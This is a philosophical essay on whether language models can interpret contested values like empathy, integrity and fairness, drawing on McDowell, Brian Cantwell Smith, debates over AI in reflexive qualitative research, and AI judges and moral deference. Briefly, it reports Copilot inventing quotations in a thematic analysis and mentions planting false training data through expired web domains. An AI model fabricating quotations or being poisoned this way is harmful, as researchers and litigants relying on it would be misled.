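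Roberts acknowledges that he does not claim to prove that thick concepts are shapeless. The main evidence is that people struggle to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on their understanding of cruelty. This is weak evidence, because shapelessness rules out even a shared feature that nobody has identified yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the comparison with water, a word people used competently long before anyone discovered H2O. Cruel acts might likewise share a feature that is not part of the meaning of "cruel" and that people would have to discover. Väyrynen also argues, in *Shapelessness in Context*, that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why no description seems to capture everything an evaluative word applies to.

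Hare thought the argument was very weak. He imagined a hard-bitten man who doesn't value kindness but can predict that other people will call someone kind, because this person resembles others they have called kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" already has a purely descriptive sense for the man to follow, which McDowell denies. Hare's man also seems to work out what people who value kindness would probably value next. That comes close to entering their outlook in imagination, and McDowell never said that one must share a community's admiration to follow it.

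### Whether there must be a pattern

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with the observation that moral judgments depend heavily on descriptive information. For example, someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he acted wrongly. She decides he acted rightly when she learns that he had to break it to save a life. She then learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first opinion.

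Jackson, Pettit and Smith base their argument against shapelessness on how people learn words like "cruel". A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, and then applies the word to new acts, mostly as other people do. If cruel acts had nothing descriptive in common, it is hard to see how her examples could guide her. They conclude that cruel acts must share a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can state it.

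A defender of shapelessness can reply that cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, and that the child learns to recognise it as she comes to understand why people mind it. The two sides then disagree about whether she could recognise cruelty without relying on some pattern in what she sees and hears.

Language models seem to offer a test of whether interpreting a value requires a human point of view. They had no human upbringing, yet they apply thick concepts to conversations they have never encountered. In the study of empathic messages, a model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This seems to favour Jackson, Pettit and Smith's position, because the model must have found some regularity to rely on.

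However, a language model is not much like McDowell's outsider, because it learns from insiders' evaluations. Its training text includes novels, apologies, advice columns and long arguments over whether a remark was tactful. McDowell allowed that someone might coin a neutral word for what tactful acts share, but he suspected that nobody could learn it "except parasitically on a mastery of the full-blown evaluative expression". A model that learned about tact from people who care about it may be parasitic in this way, so its success is compatible with shapelessness.

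That success is much harder to reconcile with the claim that machines can't apply thick concepts. If a model can apply them without having an outlook, an outlook isn't necessary. If absorbing so much human writing amounts to entering an outlook in imagination, machines can do that too.

A defender of the argument could say that models succeed only where a rough description is enough. Roberts points out that a shapeless concept can still have such a description, for example that tact has something to do with other people's feelings. If the defender is right, models should do well on ordinary cases and badly on odd ones, such as the tactful interruption. The low agreement between models and experts over whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions might be an example. But this is one result from older models, and the experts did not agree especially well with each other on that question either.

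A fairer test of shapelessness would keep the insiders' evaluations out of the training data. Researchers could describe thousands of acts in neutral terms, mark the tactful ones with a made-up word, and see whether a system trained only on these descriptions could label new acts correctly. Success on unusual cases would be good evidence of a pattern that outsiders can detect. Failure would be weaker evidence against one, since the system might have had too few examples. The descriptions would be hard to write, because ordinary verbs such as "insult" and "console" are already evaluative.

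Even perfect prediction of what people would say might not be enough to interpret a contested value. Suppose a model correctly predicts that only half the hospital's staff would call the weeping nurse's reply empathic. The management still does not know whether to praise the reply. Insiders can also decide that their own usage was wrong. Nurses on a ward who have always praised brisk cheerfulness as kindness may realise that the cheerfulness frightened patients. A system that only predicted how the staff use the word would keep labelling it kindness until the staff changed their minds.

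### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a broader distinction, between reckoning and judgment, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He thinks computers, including those that learn from data, do reckoning. They manipulate words, numbers, images and other representations of things in the world, but only the people who use the computers understand what the representations are about.

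Smith defines judgment as dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Smith thinks someone who judges must distinguish the world from her description of it, defer to the world when the two differ, and care whether she gets it right. This draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

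Suppose the hospital's scoring guide gives points for naming the harm, apologising and explaining what happened. One reply does all three, but it is so polished that the patient's widow feels a lawyer wrote it. A system that only reckons will give the reply full marks. A person who judges will suspect that the guide is flawed, because she was trying to find out whether someone had treated the widow decently, not whether the reply fit the guide.

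This is a good description of what the hospital should want from a reader, but it may not distinguish people from machines. Smith does not say that only humans could ever judge, and he knows that people often fall short. A tired manager who ticks boxes is reckoning in much the same sense as a machine. Smith was also writing before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. A current model can criticise a scoring guide if asked, and may well notice that the letter sounds like a lawyer's.

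Smith's supporters can reply that such criticism is only more text, and that the model has nothing at stake if the widow goes away hurt. That seems reasonable for current systems, although what goes on inside them is disputed. The reply could support either of two conclusions. One is that a system with nothing at stake will eventually fail to notice that its categories don't fit, which researchers can test. The other is that the system's output isn't judgment even if it's always correct, in which case the hospital would need a reason to want judgment as well as correct answers.

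### Whether society's concepts are in the text

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that a system can grasp a moral concept without human experience. On their theory, a concept consists of its links to other things. A child learns what fairness is by gradually connecting the word with effort, reward, rules and complaints. The concept of fairness consists of all the connections that people in a society have made, many of which conflict.

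Pock and colleagues argue that a language model trained on enough text will reproduce society's web of connections, including its contradictions, and so already grasps morality "in concept". They are therefore wary of alignment, the further training developers use to make a model's output fit chosen values. They think it removes moral systems the model had already absorbed and leaves the idiosyncratic values of the people who did the training, though they accept that some alignment is necessary in practice.

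McDowell and Smith treat the lack of a standpoint as a defect, while Pock and colleagues see it as partly an advantage. They argue that no single coherent agent could understand all of a society's moral thinking, because each person sees it from a particular standpoint. A model can represent many incompatible readings at once. That would be useful when the hospital's management wants to know what empathy could mean, because the clinician, the chaplain and the complaints clerk would each probably overlook somebody else's view.

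Knowing every conception of integrity in circulation is much less useful when the management has to decide whether the junior doctor acted with integrity, because it doesn't settle which conception should count. The management has to prioritise one context over another, and Pock and colleagues accept that models don't do this as people do.

There are also reasons to doubt that models contain the whole of society's moral thinking. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that cultures with strong oral traditions may be lost among the other voices in the training data, and that the data reflect the injustices of the society that produced them. When researchers asked models to choose between kidney patients, the models' answers varied far less than people's. Pock and colleagues could attribute this to alignment, since their claim is about unaligned models, but most people use models that have been aligned.

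The argument is theoretical, with no experiments, and depends largely on the assumption that having a concept just means having the right connections. If so, a model with those connections has the concept. Smith would say that this theory describes the connections well but leaves out anyone who uses the concept to pursue a goal.

### Reflexive analysis and the letter from 419 researchers

Qualitative researchers, who interpret what people say in material such as interviews and diaries, have had a more practical version of this argument. In thematic analysis, a common method, the researcher attaches short labels called codes to passages and groups the codes into themes. In 2006, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described six phases of this work: getting to know the material, coding it, developing themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing the report.

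In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher creates themes by engaging with the interviews rather than finding them there already formed. Her history, training and politics inform this work, and she has to examine how they shape her reading and tell her readers about it. Braun and Clarke do not expect two researchers to produce the same themes, and they reject using agreement between coders, measured by statistics such as kappa, to test quality.

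For example, suppose two researchers study what the hospital's patients mean when they write that "nobody listened". One, a former ward nurse, notices how many letters describe staff who were listening while doing other things. The other, who lost his mother after a long illness, notices how often a relative had already mentioned the symptom that turned out to matter. Neither is mistaken, and the hospital could learn from both.

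In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine, 2025), 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries argue that a machine cannot take part in reflexive analysis. The method requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", they argue, so using generative AI for it is inconsistent with the method. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, which would apply even to a machine that interpreted perfectly.

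According to De Paoli's *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), the letter calls generative AI inappropriate in all phases of reflexive work, including the initial coding. This goes further than saying that a person should be in charge. De Paoli also quotes the sentence "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", which would cover many methods that aren't reflexive.

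Several replies accept much of the letter's reasoning but reject its ban. *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (Greenhalgh, 2026) shares the letter's core concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm. Greenhalgh thinks the important question is who has epistemic authority, meaning whose interpretation counts, so she distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) compares generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use, and argues that AI can legitimately support reflexive work if the researcher keeps close control.

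Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, object that "generative AI" covers many models rather than a single method, and that researchers can configure and run some of these models on their own computers. They suggest using a model to propose alternative readings and to find negative cases, passages that do not fit the researcher's interpretation. The researcher would document her prompts, check her results on material she had set aside, and pay attention to the model's biases. They call this "technological reflexivity".

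All these replies leave the interpretation to a person, so the remaining disagreement is largely over coding. If coding is clerical work that comes before interpretation, a machine can do it and the researcher can interpret the results. But if a researcher develops her interpretation by deciding, passage by passage, what to label, using a machine's codes would mean starting from a reading that isn't hers. The former nurse might never have noticed the distracted listening if a machine had already coded those passages as "staff attitude".

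The suggestion from Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer partly avoids this problem. A researcher who codes the letters herself and then asks a model what she has missed still brings her own standpoint to the material. She could ask a colleague the same question, and nobody would think the analysis had stopped being hers. The letter's ban on AI in every phase seems too broad for this case, at least on methodological grounds.

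### Errors, understanding and definitions

People on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate three claims: that machines get things wrong, that they sort material without understanding it, and that some methods by definition require a human being. Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim.

Machines misclassify material, and researchers can test for this by comparing a machine's work with the material and with careful human work. Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot five sets of interviews to analyse. De Paoli re-examined one set, from a study that interviewed 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners. Copilot produced eight themes about the parents and none about the practitioners. It made up seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

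De Paoli blames the set-up, in which the researchers gave Copilot all the interviews at once, along with a long prompt asking for every phase of the analysis. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to code one interview at a time, then merged the duplicate codes and grouped the rest into themes. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. He also checked 21 of the 273 quotations from a further run on all the interviews, and traced all 21 to the data.

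This is a real improvement, but the test was small. Even if the model invented one quotation in ten, a sample of 21 would contain no invented quotations about one time in ten. In four of the 21, the model had cut some of the speaker's words, and in the example De Paoli prints, it joined the remaining pieces without marking the cut. He counts this as tightening, though a strict reader would call the quotation altered. He also matched the model's themes to those in the original study himself, mostly by their labels. And because he changed both the model and the procedure, his results cannot show which change caused the improvement.

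Even a larger test of this kind could detect only some errors. An invented quotation is wrong under any method, and so is leaving out 21 of the 33 participants. But a difference between a machine's themes and a human researcher's is not in itself an error, because researchers using the reflexive method are also expected to differ from one another.

**Machines classify without understanding.** De Paoli quotes the letter as calling generative AI "simulated intelligence only". He replies in the manner of Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they perform. De Paoli argues that nobody can directly observe understanding in other people either, so researchers should judge a system by what it produces. His demand for evidence is fair, but his comparison is not quite even-handed, because people have other reasons to credit one another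 with understanding, such as having similar bodies and lives.

If understanding means being able to explain a judgment and adjust it when the facts change, experiments can detect it. Suppose a model criticises the hospital because nobody rang the daughter while her father lay in the corridor. Researchers could add that she had asked the ward not to ring her at work and see whether the model changes its assessment for that reason. They could also add an irrelevant detail to check that the assessment stays the same. Studying the model's internal workings might show whether it used the relevant fact or only reacted to the wording.

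If understanding requires feeling, or caring about the outcome, no result of this kind would settle whether a system understands. The critic would then have to explain what goes wrong when a system without feelings sorts the letters. De Paoli quotes Nguyen and Welch (2025) as saying that these models' limits come from their basic design, and that neither better prompts nor larger scale will remove them. To the extent that this is a prediction about errors, a model of the same design that stopped making them would refute it.

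**The method needs a human by definition.** If reflexive analysis means a researcher working through her own standpoint, an analysis without a researcher isn't reflexive, however perceptive it is. Similarly, a portrait painted by someone other than its subject isn't a self-portrait, even if it is a better painting. No test of a machine's output could refute this claim, because it is about who does the analysis. De Paoli thinks it is a category mistake to reject an adequate analysis on the grounds that interpretation is inherently human. That is a good reply to someone who says the analysis must be poor, but it doesn't answer someone who says only that it isn't reflexive.

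De Paoli also describes some of his own choices as reflexivity, such as reusing familiar code and setting the model to give stable output. Reporting these choices is good practice, but it differs from asking how a researcher's own life has shaped their reading of a parent's account of fear and shame.

Evidence can still bear on whether the definition is worth keeping. There would be little reason to insist on a standpoint if researchers with very different lives kept producing the same reflexive analyses, and more reason if their analyses differed in ways that taught their audience something.

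But an argument based on a definition applies only to the methods that the definition covers. If the hospital called a machine's work "automated theme analysis", the letter's methodological argument would not count against it. The hospital does not need anyone's standpoint to find every letter that mentions a wait in a corridor. It has more reason to want one if it is trying to understand what it was like to write to the hospital and receive a template reply.

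## Reasons to keep a judgment human even if a machine could make it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people should not give computers certain tasks, however well computers could do them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what users typed into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists hoped such programs could one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these would be correct. He still thought it wrong to give them such tasks, because they would reach even the correct decisions on a basis that no human being should accept.

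Weizenbaum's targets included John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. McCarthy replied in a review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), calling Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He stood by his question, provided it meant what people could eventually tell a computer. He also warned that vehement, vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse.

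The complaint about vagueness is fair. Weizenbaum wrote that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom while nobody knows how to make computers wise, but that objection would no longer apply if somebody found out how. His objection to the basis of the decisions would remain, but it needs an explanation of what is wrong with a basis that yields correct decisions. Philosophers and lawyers have since offered at least four explanations, which appeal to answerability, dignity, the idea that a judge should be someone who could be in the judged person's position, and a community's right to settle what its own values mean.

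Testing these arguments requires assuming a machine whose verdicts match those of the best human judges, an assumption many lawyers would not accept. Paar (2026) argues that AI systems lack the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a committee marked language models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and put the accuracy of their legal reasoning below 40%. The models included GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. But one judge made an objection that did not depend on the marks, saying that AI might help with mechanical work but "what it must never do is decide for us".

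### Which human verdicts are the best

Courts are a good place to test the four arguments, because judges regularly interpret contested values such as fairness, and the losing side has good reason to ask why it lost. Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago also show how hard it is to define what it would mean for a machine to match the best human judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges. The judges had decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the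 same materials and asked it to affirm or reverse the decision.

Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The federal judges responded to sympathy and felt less bound by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule, and by telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

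*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, describes the second experiment, in which a court had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident between two people. In Wyoming, the court had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, it had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which here was the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

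GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%.

On one reading, these results favour the machine. A court should not treat a war criminal better because the case papers make him likeable, and a litigant who gets the legally correct result about half the time does no better than chance. On the other reading, experienced judges can tell when following the rules would produce an injustice, an ability the model lacks. Posner and Saran lean towards the second view. In a lecture in April 2026, reported by UChicago News, Posner pointed out that the models decide like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A Washington Post column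 quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* concludes that the judges showed either fallibility or superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same thing.

The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, since students may be unfit to judge for reasons unrelated to following precedent. The car accident case is also poor evidence of judicial wisdom. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic party, so mercy does not explain why the judges departed from the law. Posner and Saran suggest that a loose standard lets judges avoid results that seem wrong to them. That may explain some of the departures in South Dakota, but the judges also made mistakes under Wyoming's fixed rule. The war-crimes case is better evidence of judicial wisdom, although Posner described the effect of sympathy there as marginal.

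The evidence also doesn't show that machines are formalists by nature. Posner and Saran (2025) suggest in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that the tendency is embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that. They had the model Claude draft this summary and then lightly edited it. Further training brought models' choices between kidney patients closer to people's, and it might do the same for their legal decisions. Models are also influenced by some factors outside the law. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models and found that a person's prestige swayed them less than it sways people, but that they were more inclined than people to regard victims as virtuous.

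So a developer who wanted to build the best possible judge would first have to decide whether that judge should always follow precedent or sometimes depart from it. Suppose someone decides this and builds the machine accordingly.

### Someone who owes an answer

According to the argument from answerability, someone who loses her liberty, job or child because of a decision is entitled to reasons from whoever made it. To owe her reasons, the decider must be able to defend them against criticism or admit that they were bad. A machine can produce reasons but cannot owe them to her, so a person should decide. *AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, an opinion piece in Kenya's *The Standard*, contrasts AI with a judge who "signs a ruling and stands behind it".

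Posner adds that nobody can be sure whether a model's stated reasons are what led to its decision. This is a real problem, but human judges have it too. Posner himself describes a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they reach them. Juries in many countries give no reasons, yet few people consider their verdicts illegitimate.

A better objection is that someone else could answer for the machine. An airline answers for its autopilot, and a hospital's chief executive could answer for a model that judged whether the junior doctor had acted with integrity when she reported her colleague. The executive could produce test results and explain why the hospital trusts the model, but that wouldn't tell the doctor what she wants to know, which is what was wrong with her conduct. To explain that, the executive would have to study the file, decide which of the model's reasons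 to accept and defend them as her own, and she would then be judging the case herself.

This reply preserves the argument but narrows it. The argument now requires only a person who has examined the case and will defend the verdict, even if that person did not think of the verdict first or write the reasons.

Some cases are so close that reasons cannot settle them, and deciding them is like flipping a coin. Posner says he would still want a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". People could also argue about a machine's coin flip, but they could not reproach the machine for it.

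### Dignity in the roles of judge, doctor and citizen

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues that something is missing even when nobody has made a mistake and everyone knows whom to blame if they do. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, builds on what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as persons, whatever they have achieved. Her argument runs as follows:

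1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people who come before them.
2. When a decision will change such a person's life, respect for her dignity requires someone to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing the decision for this person, with an awareness of what it will do to her.
3. Only a moral agent can do this, and AI systems are not moral agents. They lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.
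4. So a judge or doctor who only reports a machine's conclusion fails to respect her, even if every expert would have reached the same conclusion.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks a judge's "moral and emotional response" matters as well as logic, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues that a machine can output a 92% probability of guilt, but jurors have to ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too thin. She draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traced reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared taking on a judgment that belonged to God. Whitman thought that requiring unanimity gave jurors some moral comfort, because twelve people shared the burden.

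A human decision does not guarantee any of this. A magistrate who hears forty cases in a morning may barely look at the defendants. Susienka could say that the magistrate is failing in a duty that a machine could not have. That is true, but it gives the defendants little comfort. A right to a human decision would make recognition possible but would not guarantee it.

Susienka also objects that machines judge people by statistics about others, and says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This overstates the point, because a patient learns something useful when her doctor says that eight in ten people with her condition recover. Human doctors reason from such statistics too, and a language model can read a patient's whole file.

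Susienka's argument is weakest when the machine decides well and a person takes the decision seriously. Suppose a model recommends stopping a patient's treatment. Her doctor studies the recommendation, agrees with it, and sits with her for an hour. He seems to have borne the moral weight. Susienka replies that people in his position will rarely overrule the machine, because they face psychological pressure and because checking takes the time the machine was supposed to save. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. If so, the problem is how institutions use the machine, and a hospital that gave its doctors enough time might avoid it.

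### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds of equality more than empathy. They argue that because judging someone means exercising power over her, it is acceptable in a democracy of equals only if the positions could be reversed, so that the judge is also vulnerable to judgment. A machine cannot meet this condition because it can never be a defendant, even if it could predict perfectly what five years in prison would do to a person.

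A jury fits this ideal best. Twelve people leave their ordinary lives to judge a neighbour, then return to those lives, still subject to the law they applied. They therefore have a reason to be careful about how harsh that law becomes.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument fits professional judges less well. A judge with a large house is unlikely to face eviction, and a judge who decides whether to deport a foreigner cannot be deported from her own country. Supporters of the argument could reply that judges need only live under the law in general. But the equality this protects is fairly abstract, and a foreigner facing deportation may doubt that she shares in it.

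Another question is why whoever applies the law must be vulnerable to it. Legislators who set a speed limit can get speeding tickets, and hardly anyone minds that the camera can't, probably because the camera has nothing left to decide. A court that decides whether a driver took "reasonable care" has to settle what people may demand of one another, and it seems right that the people who settle this should have to live with the result. The argument is therefore stronger for contested values than for fixed rules, which GPT-5 applied so well.

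### A community's say over its own values

In 2024, an American appeals court heard *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a dispute partly about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model and wrote in a separate opinion that he found its answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. Kieffaber (2026) calls him the first federal judge with the courage to ask in writing why judges can't use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words.

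American judges often interpret a text by asking what its words ordinarily mean. A language model could help answer that, because it has learned from far more ordinary writing than any judge has read. Models could also help with questions of value. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether they can predict how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, a standard that courts apply in areas from driving to contracts. If they can, a model might represent the community better than a judge who has spent a career among lawyers.

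According to the argument from self-government, predicting what people already think would not be enough, because a community governs itself partly by deciding what its values mean. People do this case by case, as they argue over whether some conduct was fair or reasonable. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether people should follow it. She also follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values by which people live together. When people feel that their contribution makes no difference, they lose their sense of responsibility for their society.

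Outsiders might also influence the answer. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, one speaker cited research by Google computer scientists in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant false material in a model's training data. Even without sabotage, different models may interpret the same contract differently. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, therefore regards the choice of a model as an exercise of legal judgment, and it may be one that no citizen has voted on. (Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI.)

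However, a few judges, many of them unelected, already decide what "landscaping" or "reasonable care" means, and most citizens have no part in it. A community might also choose machines democratically. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks the result should prompt people to ask how trust in one another fell so low. That is a sensible response, but it does not show that a community would stop governing itself if it voted for machine judges, reviewed their decisions in public and could vote them out. The argument is much stronger against an arrangement that nobody chose, or that people could no longer reverse because they had stopped discussing such questions among themselves.

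The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks something would be lost even if the machines were perfect. Iannuccilli's *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI* quotes her view that people "would be diminished as creatures" if they could not act justly without a machine's help. Her objection is about what people would become, so it would apply even if no defendant had cause to complain.

### The case for the machine

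All four arguments compare the machine with a human judge who listens, understands and explains, but many people never get such a judge. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that she is now working on an AI decision-maker, which would make mistakes but would not have too many cases to handle in the time available.

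A delayed judgment can be as bad as a wrong one. According to *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, a self-published essay (rawveg, 2026), more than 56 million cases are waiting in India's courts. A tenant whose landlord has kept her £900 deposit may give up because a lawyer would cost more than the deposit and a hearing is two years away. She then receives no reasons and no recognition, and the community learns nothing from her case about what landlords owe tenants. A machine that gave her a fair ruling within a week would not deprive her of these things, because she would not have had them anyway.

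When people do get a hearing, irrelevant things can affect the result. Wills notes that even judges are susceptible to the order in which they hear the evidence. The lawyer Zoe McCallum argues for robot judges partly on such grounds. Downes (2026) summarises her argument in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, writing that AI knows the whole of the law, does not vary with the time of day and is less biased than people. A biased human judge also fails to recognise the defendant as an individual, for example when distrusting him because of his accent.

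Downes agrees that people are more biased than machines but says it still does not feel right for a machine to judge a person. He thinks people sense details of a case that they can't put into words. Lord Sumption predicts that the public will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human. He may be right about the public today, but people often come to accept machines they once distrusted, and a tenant who has waited two years for a decision may already feel differently.

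A stronger reply is that relying on machines could make the shortage of judges permanent. Susienka allows that a machine may sometimes be the best option, but warns that using one reduces the incentive to hire and train people. That is a serious risk for a court system as a whole. But refusing to use the machine is harder to justify to the tenant, who would go without a ruling so that governments might one day feel obliged to pay for more judges.

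Human judges are also less likely to all make the same mistake. If one judge in a hundred misunderstands a rule, the other ninety-nine will probably get it right, and an appeal court can compare their decisions. If every court uses the same model, an error in how it applies the rule affects everybody. This is a reason to keep human appeals and use more than one model, but not to leave people without a decision.

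### When people choose the machine

Private arbitration already lets people choose who will judge them. Two parties agree to have an arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court, and the result usually binds them. UChicago News describes AI-driven arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise much faster and cheaper decisions. Posner thinks AI may spread in arbitration before it does in the courts. Two building firms could, for example, freely agree to let a model decide who pays for a delay.

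The argument from answerability mostly fails because the person entitled to reasons can give up that right. Commercial parties sometimes agree, for example, that a human arbitrator need not give reasons. Someone must still answer for whether the system worked as promised, but does not have to justify its verdict.

Role reversibility is no stronger a reason to keep the judgment human in the firms' case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are concerned with the state's power over citizens who did not agree to it, while the firms' power over each other comes from their agreement. The firms also never had a judge who owed them recognition. Susienka says that she would not prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, and gives the example of someone who has suffered biased treatment in a country with a history of it. Such a person might reasonably find the machine more respectful.

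Only the self-government argument still largely applies, because the parties cannot give up something that belongs to everyone else. One dispute between builders makes little difference, but if a few models decided millions of disputes between customers and companies, their decisions would in effect set the standard for fair dealing, and people outside the companies might never see how. Human arbitration already has some of this effect because it usually happens in private, so the argument is partly an objection to private justice, whether people or machines provide it.

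The choice also has to be free. A customer does not freely waive her rights by ticking a box to accept a machine arbitrator when every phone company uses the same terms. Nor does a defendant in jail who must choose between a machine's verdict this month and a human trial in two years. In criminal cases, the victim and the public also have an interest in who imposes the punishment, and Chakravarti regards a jury's verdict as a sign that people are willing to be accountable for it.

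The hospital could offer the junior doctor a similar choice, between a panel of senior staff who have worked for years with the colleague she reported and a model given the same file. She might sensibly choose the model, and she could not then complain that no human had judged her. But her colleague has not agreed to that choice, though the verdict will affect his reputation too. And the other doctors on the ward, who will take the verdict as guidance on when to report a mistake, have had no say in what the hospital means by integrity.

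## Taking moral advice from a machine and deferring to it

Most people who put a moral question to a machine want advice before they act. Suppose the junior doctor asks a language model what integrity requires of her on the tenth day, when her colleague still has not told the patient about the misread scan. According to one proposal, the machine assists her judgment if its answer helps her see why she should tell the patient, or why she should wait, but replaces her judgment if she accepts its verdict on trust, which philosophers call moral deference.

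### The argument against moral deference

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Howell (2012) sees nothing wrong with relying on his phone's map to get around New York, where he doesn't know the streets well. He then imagines a Google application that answers any moral question a user types in. Many people feel that relying on this application would be worse than relying on the map, even if its answers were always right, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

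*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes the same puzzle between friends. Someone who is unsure about eating meat can trust a friend who tells her that animals suffer. She can also take the friend's moral advice and assess it critically. But if the friend only says that eating meat is wrong, it seems important for her to make up her own mind. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure" moral testimony.

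Applied to machines, the argument against deference goes like this:

1. Ideally, people reach their moral judgments by grasping the reasons that make them true.
2. Someone who accepts a verdict on trust may come to know that it is true, but she does not thereby grasp the reasons.
3. So someone who defers falls short of the ideal, even when the verdict is correct.
4. If she holds a judgment only because a machine supplied it, the judgment is not her own.
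5. So a machine whose verdicts she accepts on trust has replaced her judgment.

Hills defends the first three steps for advice between people. The other two steps are needed to derive a distinction between assisting and replacing moral judgment from her view.

The second step concedes that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting others. Some philosophers would deny this because they think there is no moral knowledge or that moral experts are too hard to identify. Hills finds neither reason convincing. Someone who thought there was no moral knowledge should stop making moral judgments altogether, not insist on making her own. And if disagreement makes other people's judgments unreliable, it makes hers unreliable too. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Robert Hopkins, who also accepts that testimony can provide moral knowledge but thinks some further norm rules out relying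 on it.

For Hills, what deference leaves out is moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. Suppose the doctor ought to tell the patient because he needs to know about the delay to make decisions about his treatment. She understands why she ought to tell him if she believes this and could, in the right circumstances:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why she ought to tell him;
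2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out that she ought to tell him from the facts about his treatment;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a similar case;
5. give the right reason if she knew only that she ought to tell him;
6. give the right reason in a similar case if she knew only the conclusion.

One person can't simply hand these abilities to another. Hills compares them to know-how, like riding a bike, which takes practice. She thinks they matter partly because they help a person judge new cases, and partly because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of self-interest. Hills adds a second shopkeeper who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. The second shopkeeper's motives may be good, but he is not responding to the reasons himself.

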